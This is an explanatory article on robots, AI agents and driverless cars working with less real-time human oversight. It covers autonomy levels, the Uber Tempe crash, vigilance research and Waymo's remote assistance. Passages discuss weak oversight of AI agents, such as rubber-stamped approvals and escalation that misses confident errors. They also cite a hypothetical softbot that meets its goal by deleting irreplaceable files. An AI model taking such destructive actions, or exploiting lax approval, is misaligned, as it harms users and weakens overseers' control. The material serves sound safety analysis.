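# Robots and Software Agents Working with Less Real-Time Human Oversight

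## What real-time supervision is and the ways it is reduced

Real-time supervision of a machine, or real-time oversight, means that a person watches the machine's actions, approves them, or can stop them while they happen. People long took this for granted, since a driver sat in the car, an operator stood beside the press, and a clerk read the computer's letter before posting it. Cars, delivery robots, drones, trading programs and AI systems now often act without anyone following each step, in streets, markets and websites shared with the public. Engineers can partly make up for the missing supervisor by testing a machine before release and reading its records afterwards, but neither practice can stop an action already under way.

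A robot is a machine that senses and acts on the physical world, such as a vacuum cleaner that steers itself around furniture. A software bot is a program that acts inside a computer network, usually by fixed rules, such as one that posts the weather to a chat channel every morning. An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. The boundaries between these categories are loose, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent", even among the companies that sell them. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition covers language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. An agent that asked permission before every step could meet Anthropic's definition but arguably not OpenAI's,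 so one can infer little about a system's supervision from the word "agent" alone.

The usual terms for supervision describe the person's role. A person *in the loop* approves each action, as when a banking app prepares a transfer and waits for a thumbprint. A person *on the loop* watches and can step in, like a driver who uses cruise control but keeps a foot near the brake. When the person is *out of the loop*, nobody has the job of stepping in. For example, a spam filter discards messages on its own, and the mailbox owner may or may not check them later.

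### The scales of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a machine decides and does without a person's input. The oldest scale in common use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a distant operator could work a submersible's arms and sensors with varying amounts of help from a computer. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer can share a single decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for the person. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports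 only if it decides to. At level 10 the computer decides everything and can ignore the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most for supervision, though it looks small. At level 6, the system no longer waits for an absent supervisor before it acts.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces a recent scale for AI agents back through the levels of driving automation to this scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued the driving levels in 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, explains them by what the person in the driver's seat has to do. At levels 0 to 2, that person is driving and must supervise constantly, even with their feet off the pedals and even when a level 2 feature is both steering and controlling the speed. At level 3,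 the person is not driving but must take over when the feature requests it, as with the handout's example of a "traffic jam chauffeur". A level 4 feature never requires a takeover but works only under limited conditions, as in a local driverless taxi. A level 5 feature can drive everywhere and in all weather without requiring a takeover.

Level 3 doesn't fit any of the three loop positions well. The person is not really on the loop because they may look away, but they are not out of it either because they must return when asked.

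This scale measures the role that the design assigns to the person. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the level to the feature in use at the moment, not to the car as a whole, so one car can run at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in the village. It also defines the role as the one expected of the person, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it.

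For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels by the role of the user. They illustrated all five with one request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and kept the model, the tools and the computer the same throughout:

- As an *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
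- As a *collaborator*, the user shares a plan with the agent, splits the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user answers the agent's questions about direction and can pause it or ask for changes, but may have no way of taking direct control.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs a signature on a consequential step.
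- As an *observer*, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

These levels differ in how much user involvement developers build in, but the same label can cover different arrangements. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the levels for public offices, and its observer "monitors and can intervene". The observer in the original scheme can only shut the agent down, so a supervisor who spots a small mistake six hours into a job cannot steer the agent to correct it.

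### Capability, permission and what the supervisor really does

Feng and his co-authors argue that a machine does not automatically move up these scales as it gets better. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent can still have to consult its user before each action. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work for ExxonMobil, built a company procedure on the same idea in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare agents to employees, who often know how to do a task but still need a signature. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling. They then choose an allowed level at or below that ceiling, based on the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it, and who would answer for it. In the paper's worked example, a data engineering agent with a high capability rating gets a lower allowed level.

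Actual supervision is distinct from both capability and permission. Suppose an agent could restructure a customer database alone, but its owner requires an administrator to approve each change. The administrator, who has seen four hundred harmless requests this month, clicks "yes" in under a second. The agent is highly capable and its permissions are narrow, but it receives almost no supervision, even though a person is formally in the loop. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver level, along with the difficulty of getting an agent to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. Supervision can also exceed what the permissions require, as when engineers watch a machine through its first week.

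Real-time supervision is hard for outsiders to measure. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues proposed reading the code that runs an agent and scoring it for impact and oversight, which is cheap and avoids running anything dangerous. But even when the code includes an approval step, it doesn't show whether anyone reads the requests. Feng's group make a similar objection and suggest a test in which a standby user gives the agent more and more help until it reaches a set success rate. That would show how much help the agent needs, but not how much attention a tired administrator will give it.

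### Four quantities for comparing cases

Since an autonomy level leaves so much open, it helps to ask four more concrete things about any arrangement.

*Machines per supervisor* is the number of machines one person supervises at the same time. *Time available to intervene* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point where stepping in no longer helps, during which the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and act. The *share of actions a person sees* includes only actions that somebody looks at before or while they happen, so an unread log does not count. *Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the action with reasonable effort and expense. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's change to a shared code store, which a colleague can roll back, with a command to an industrial chemical process, which nobody can undo. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility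 is a property of the action and does not depend on who authorised it, so a manager's signature does not make a payment easier to recover.

Suppose a small wholesaler uses four AI agents, one for each warehouse, to pay suppliers' invoices. Together they make 200 payments a day. One clerk must approve any payment above $5,000, which comes to ten a day, and the bank sends all payments at the top of each hour. The clerk therefore supervises four agents, sees 5% of their payments, and has at most an hour to intervene. A payment is easy to cancel until the bank sends it, but hard to recover afterward.

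Suppose one payment in a hundred is wrong, or two a day, and the clerk spots nine out of ten of the wrong ones that reach the desk. If the errors are spread evenly across all payments, the clerk catches 2 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.09 a day, or about one every eleven working days, while twenty-one others go out. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the ten large payments could account for most of the money, and which actions a person sees can matter more than how many.

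The firm could also hold all payments until five o'clock, so that an invoice paid at ten in the morning could be cancelled for the next seven hours. The agents would be as autonomous as before, and the clerk would still be an approver in Feng's sense, but if a supplier rang at noon to query an amount, the firm could cancel the payment before the money went out.

A weak value on one quantity can be tolerable if another is strong. Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal page. Nobody checks its steps, but this is defensible because the agent can only read outside sources and cannot alter any official record.

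### Why people stop watching

The most obvious reason to reduce supervision is cost. If the wholesaler's clerk spent two minutes checking each of the 200 payments, the work would take six hours and forty minutes, and the firm would save little by automating it. A robotaxi with a paid driver behind the wheel has the same problem. Savings begin when one person can serve several machines. The number one person can serve before some must wait is the *fan-out*. If each machine needs three minutes of help every half hour, the fan-out is at most ten, and lower in practice because several machines may need help at once.

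Some systems act too quickly or too often for a person to supervise in real time, even with an unlimited budget. A trading program can send thousands of orders while a person reads one. A coding agent works more slowly but may issue hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and a person who has to approve each one soon stops reading the permission prompts.

A poor link between operator and machine limits real-time supervision but does not always rule it out. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank noted that submersibles without a cable could do little more than follow simple pre-programmed paths or home in on a target, because pictures reached the operator too slowly for steering by hand. He proposed drawing a prediction of the vehicle's movement over the old picture, and in simulations this let operators steer well under conditions that otherwise made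 control practically impossible. If the link fails completely, the machine needs a *safe state*, a condition it can enter by itself when it cannot continue, such as parking off the road.

As another reason, Feng's group suggest that users may make the result worse by intervening when the material is too complex for them to follow. They do not say how common this is.

### Removing a check and moving it

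An organisation that removes the person watching a robot or software agent may replace them with nothing. More often, a person or automated system still checks whether an action should go ahead, but at another time or from another place.

People can move the check to before the action. At the fourth of the five permission levels in the ExxonMobil scheme, they set goals and limits in advance and leave the individual steps to the system, even the irreversible ones. According to the scheme, failures at this level come mostly from mistakes in the design or the instructions, and nobody is there to notice them as they play out. People can also check after the action, as when an auditor samples the previous day's payments. This works to the extent that the firm can still reverse the payments.

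Real-time supervision can also go to a *distant person*. In *teleoperation*, that person directly controls the machine's movements. In *remote assistance*, the person answers the machine's questions or advises it while the machine keeps control of its own movements, which is how Waymo's driverless taxis get help. This distinction is recent in road vehicles. SAE's driving automation standard gained terms for remote support only in its 2021 revision, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

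Finally, *another program* can do the checking. A permission classifier is an AI model that allows or blocks another model's actions in place of a human approver. In Feng's scheme even the "user" may be an AI, so an agent can have an approver with no human involved. Safin and Balta treat replacing a human with a specialised agent as an increase in autonomy, which seems right. They also separate a *checkpoint*, a pause that always comes at the same step, from an *escalation*, where the agent stops when it judges that it has reached its limit. Escalation saves much human time, but it relies on the agent to recognise its own mistakes, so a confident mistake never reaches the person. Partly for such reasons, some laws, including the EU AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems.

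### Two early statements of the problem

Computer scientists worried about unsupervised software well before it could do much. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of its examples, a "softbot", or software robot, is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

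Their remedy is to have the program that plans the agent's steps check each action before the agent takes it. A constraint called *dont-disturb* takes a condition C. A plan satisfies the constraint if every instance of C that is true when the agent gets its order is still true after each of the agent's actions. For files, C could be "this file is on the backup tape, or it still exists". Before adding a deletion to the plan, the planner tests whether it would make C false. If so, the planner must copy the file to tape first or drop the deletion and look for another way. A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires only that C be true again at the end, so that an agent which unpacks files to search them packs them up afterwards. *Dont-disturb* overrides the user's order, and the order overrides *restore*.

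The scheme assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that nothing changes except by the agent's own actions, and that every action has a predictable result. These assumptions don't hold on a street or a shared website, and Weld and Etzioni wrote that relaxing them was the most important work left to do. Someone also has to anticipate the harm, since a rule that protects documents doesn't protect photographs.

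Wallach and Allen (2009) started from a difficulty similar to this last one in *Moral Machines*. They called the software of autonomous systems "ethically blind" because it makes choices without explicit moral reasoning. They were equally concerned with physical and virtual machines. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach explains that they coined "(ro)bots" to cover both, and names power grids, financial networks and lethal weapons as the areas where computers were most likely to hurt a number of people. A post on the book's blog, *6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans* (2008), predicts that a computer's decision will sooner or later cause a disaster, probably in circumstances its designers could not have foreseen. If that is right, no list of protected conditions will be complete, and Wallach and Allen concluded that machines would have to weigh moral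 considerations for themselves. Weld and Etzioni had considered richer models of harm but set them aside because an agent that had to prove each action harmless before taking it might never act.

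## The safety driver in Uber's 2018 test-car death

Just before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car.

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, a trained operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. In principle, this was close to the strongest form of real-time supervision, because she had only one machine to watch, could see everything it did, and could stop it by braking.

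### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States without assigning legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

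| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | None yet | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Clear of the car | No change |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and standing still | No change |
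| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | No room left to steer around her; one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
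| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the record of the object's past positions. A newly labelled object therefore had no known direction, and the software usually treated it as stationary. If the label lasted a little longer, the software inferred a direction from it. Because vehicles and bicycles normally travel along their lanes, it predicted that she would continue up the road beside the car. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

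The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because a false detection could make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alarm when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

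Removing the delay alone would have helped little, and far less than avoiding the 4.4 seconds of relabelling before it. The software also let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7. Braking that way for 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph, and it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

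The Volvo came with a factory emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, restaged the crash with a standard car and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before reaching it.

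That left Vasquez, the safety driver, to prevent the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward where she had put it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash, but Vasquez had about one second.

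### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other sat alongside with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything odd. Uber then gave the driver both jobs and installed a tablet to make the note-taking simpler. The company said the change let it increase the number of test cars.

The tablet made the work easier, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it. The NTSB also considered the second person a safeguard, because they might spot a hazard and their presence reminded the driver to do the job. With a colleague in the car, it would have been harder for the driver to stream a television show for forty minutes.

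Uber could also check on its operators through a camera in every car that pointed at them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers used the footage to identify 18 operators who had broken the rule against phones, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. But they seldom looked at footage unless someone had reported a problem, and nobody had reported Vasquez. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash.

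### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Psychologists had been studying this kind of job since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His 1948 paper described a laboratory version of the task. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, about once every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report it.

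Psychologists call the decline in people's detection of rare events during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the problem as it affects tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came in the first 15 minutes.

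A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging participants to try harder, also largely restored it, but may have worked mainly because it interrupted them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that breaks, interruptions and feedback on performance reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive has no effect.

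Researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers might become less able to tell a signal from the background, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. They might see just as well but want more evidence before reporting anything, which psychologists call a shift in criterion. Or they might stop looking for a while, which reduces both correct and false reports and can look like a mixture of the other two. Recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues cite find the best support for a stricter criterion and for lapses of attention.

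Vasquez's case looks like a lapse, but it doesn't fit the clock experiments well. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 15 minutes after the car reached public roads, too early for a long watch to explain it. The NTSB attributed her behaviour to *automation complacency*, a drop in attention among people who supervise a system that rarely fails. In the research it reviewed, people were worse at detecting failures when failures were less common. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and if nothing goes wrong on that many trips, a glance at a phone comes to seem safe.

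Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why better machines do not fix this. Writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, she observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. The operator's skill fades through disuse, yet handling a fault takes more skill than normal running. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing, which manual operators used to get by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

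She considered monitoring itself "an impossible task", partly because engineers had installed the computer to make decisions faster and better than the person now checking them. She also wrote that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces results from three laboratories in which people still caught between half and three-quarters of the signals at the end of the session. A person who catches that many is useful, but should not be the final safeguard.

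She argued that when a process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In Tempe, Uber instead relied on a person to deal with emergencies too sudden for its software to handle within its braking limits.

### How long people need to take back control

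A driver who has looked away needs time to see what is happening, decide and act. Most experiments measure this time from a *takeover request*, the car's alert for the driver to take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 44 mph, a car covers about 53 metres in 2.72 seconds. The review's average for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers was much lower, at 1.14 seconds.

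How quickly a driver takes over also depends on what they were doing. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers respond more slowly when they are holding a device or doing something visual. They respond faster when the situation is more urgent, or when they can hear or feel the alert rather than only see it. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, researchers alerted drivers only after the car had drifted 1.5 metres sideways. Drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel in about 1.3 seconds and the car back in a safe position after 4.16 seconds. Drivers who had been watching videos took 4.74 seconds to get the car back to a safe position.

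Designers can't safely use any of these averages as the time to allow drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals can take much longer than the mean, and that the people who crash are the outliers. Drivers who respond quickly may still respond badly. In a study described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, some drivers pressed the brake and then could do nothing more to avoid the collision.

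Cars on sale can give far less warning than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane. Uber's alarm in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

### Cameras and alerts

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, had the same job as Vasquez without the training, and there were many more of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard was visible for five seconds or more before impact, about as long as Herzberg was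 visible to Uber's sensors.

Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts and checks on the driver. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had continued to crash. Those crashes are a reason to doubt those particular alerts, but they don't show how many other crashes the alerts prevented.

When Uber resumed testing, it used a more direct method, with a camera that tracked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. This should help, since the vigilance experiments suggest that interruptions and feedback work better than telling people to pay attention. It would very probably have caught Vasquez looking away early in her shift.

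Monitoring a driver's attention would not catch someone who looks at the road but fails to act. In a test-track study published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour, then put an obstacle in its way. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them, or 28%, drove into the obstacle while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it. Such monitoring fixes the failure seen in the Tempe video, looking away from the road, but does little to change the driver's underlying trust in the machine.

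### Who answered for the death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

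In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminally charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the safety driver, for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Many people saw the case as an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

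The idea fits Vasquez only in part. She had control of the car, because touching the brake or the wheel would have switched the software off at once, and Uber's rules and training had told her to watch the road. A driver who killed someone while streaming television in an ordinary car would expect prosecution. But she had no say over the disabled Volvo brakes, the one-second delay, the empty seat beside her or the footage that nobody reviewed. A different decision about any of these could have changed the outcome, and the people who made those decisions faced no charges. Her conviction seems defensible given what she did, but it also seems a poor way to make the next test programme safer.

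The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility differently. Once the government has authorised a vehicle as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for that instead. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car issues a proper request and allows enough time. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies.

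The Act would not have protected Vasquez, however. Under it, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. A test car that depends on a watchful operator does not meet that condition, so the operator keeps the duties of a driver. Because the Act relieves only people the car does not need, a safety driver's legal position is about the same as it was in Arizona.

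### Emptying the seat

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It went back to having two people in each car and left Volvo's automatic braking system switched on. The revised software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for jaywalkers, and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit two years after testing resumed.

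The industry has since moved toward cars with nobody on board to monitor them. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August that Tesla's cars in Austin appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Nuro, Lucid and Uber have planned a driverless taxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area. Remote staff can do some of the safety driver's work, but they are unlikely to manage an emergency that lasts 1.2 seconds.

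Even a bored human watcher is worth keeping until the software is good enough without one, so the poor record of watchers does not by itself justify removing them. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its operator catches 95% of them. The car will crash once every 20,000 miles. Now suppose better software makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, and the operator, lulled by this, catches only half. The car will crash once every 200,000 miles, and removing the operator would double the number of crashes.

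Showing that an automated driving system is good enough takes a great deal of driving. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which drops below 5% once *n* reaches 3/*r*. American roads see roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Developers therefore rely on more common events, such as minor collisions, and on simulation.

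Miles driven with an operator on board have to be interpreted carefully, because when the operator steps in and prevents a crash, the intervention also hides the software's failure. The developer has to review every intervention and work out what the car would have done without it. It also has to list every task the design leaves to the operator and show what will perform it once the operator is gone. Uber's list would have included noticing jaywalkers and braking in emergencies beyond the software's limits, and in March 2018 nothing else on board was ready to do either. The car must also be able to reach a safe state without help when something breaks.

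Arizona required very little of this. Under an order its governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that the cars could reach such a condition and complied with federal standards. The state's transportation department had no process for checking that these statements were true. Companies with an operator in the seat didn't have to submit a statement, so Uber filed none. The NTSB wanted the state to require a plan for managing inattentive operators before it allowed any tests, and to have experts review the plan.

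## Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. When the software can't confidently choose what to do, it can send a question to a person at a desk in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. These assistants have a very different job from Uber's safety driver in Tempe, because they don't watch a car between requests and usually know nothing about its trip until a question reaches them.

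### How a car gets help

Waymo's driving software can send a request to a remote assistant when it encounters something ambiguous, according to the company's letter to Senator Edward Markey (McNamara, 2026). The software may do this even if it could confidently carry on, much as a driver might ask a passenger to confirm that a side road is closed. Waymo's system then assigns the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question.

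While a request is pending, the software stays in control of the car and keeps working on the problem. McNamara, who runs Waymo's operations, wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. The average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant needs to look at the scene and respond. The assistant then returns to a pool to wait for the next request, which will probably come from another car.

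In demonstrations that Waymo published in 2024, the assistant worked from the car's live camera feeds and a computer drawing of what its sensors had detected. Zoox, another robotaxi company, gives its staff a similar view. In its own letter to Markey, Zoox wrote that staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the software's next planned action.

The simplest requests are about the cabin, such as whether a passenger has left it dirty. In others, the assistant identifies something on the road. In the hardest, the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle. The software checks the suggested path against sensor data and can reject it or wait. One of Waymo's videos shows a car holding off on taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

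If the connection fails, the car should enter its safe state by finding a place to pull over on its own. Aurora has a similar rule for its driverless trucks. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Remote assistants work in short bursts, which largely avoids the vigilance decrement. But this worsens another problem Bainbridge described, which is that operators lack a feel for what the process has been doing. A safety driver has at least travelled down the street, while a remote assistant has a few seconds to understand a scene that may have been developing for a minute. Waymo also scores its assistants on correctness and handling time, so it has to make sure that pressure to work quickly doesn't lead to more mistakes.

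### Moving a stopped car

A separate group, the Event Response Team, handles the most serious events. Its members all work in the United States and are Waymo's most experienced assistants. They respond to collisions, talk to passengers and police, and arrange towing. When a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, a remote worker called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

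The team also has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A team member can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Even with these limits, this comes close to remote driving. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. In Tesla's letter to Markey, Steakley (2026) wrote that they can nudge a car a short distance forward or back, lock its doors, restart its systems or change its route. If all of that fails, they can drive it, but they can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a rare last resort that saves waiting for someone to come and move a badly placed car.

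Delay matters much more when the operator controls the car directly. Suppose pictures take 150 milliseconds to reach the operator and commands take the same time to return. In those 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 27 centimetres at 2 mph, not counting the operator's reaction time. Waymo gives this sensitivity to delay as its reason for never having used remote driving, and it probably also explains Tesla's low speed cap.

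### How many cars each assistant serves

Waymo's post *Advice, not control* (February 17, 2026) reported that about 70 assistants, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any given time. The fleet then had 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 per assistant. The fleet total includes cars that were parked, charging or in a workshop, so the number on the road per assistant was lower.

Waymo's weekly totals give a better idea of the workload. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week. The fleet made about 400,000 trips and drove 4 million miles a week, or about 34 trips and 340 miles for each hour an assistant worked. If the cars averaged 15 mph, about 23 were moving for every assistant on duty.

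This also roughly limits how often assistants can help. If each answer took 30 seconds and assistants never had a break, each could give 120 answers an hour, or about three and a half per trip. The true figure must be lower, because assistants need slack for busy periods. But the limit is consistent both with cars that seldom need help and with cars that need it on most trips.

Waymo has grown a good deal since February. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November, and the company was then making more than half a million trips a week. It has published no newer count of assistants. If there were still 70, there would be about 64 vehicles for each, but Waymo had said it would adjust staffing to demand and that software improvements were reducing requests per mile.

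Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to the assistants' workload in the worst hour. Each assistant can cover many cars only if the cars request help at different times, and during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, many requested it at once.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies declined to say how often their vehicles get help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

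Waymo called the figures a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its software. May Mobility wrote that companies measure these things differently, so a comparison could mislead. These arguments have some merit, because a low request rate could mean either that the software is very capable or that it drives on when it should ask for help. But that is a reason to publish more numbers, such as how many requests a person answers, how many answers change what the car does and how many answers turn out to be wrong. A regulator would learn a lot from the number of wrong answers, which no company has published.

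In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, spent several days at one of its sites and confirmed that the programme followed an industry code on remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't give the public an error rate.

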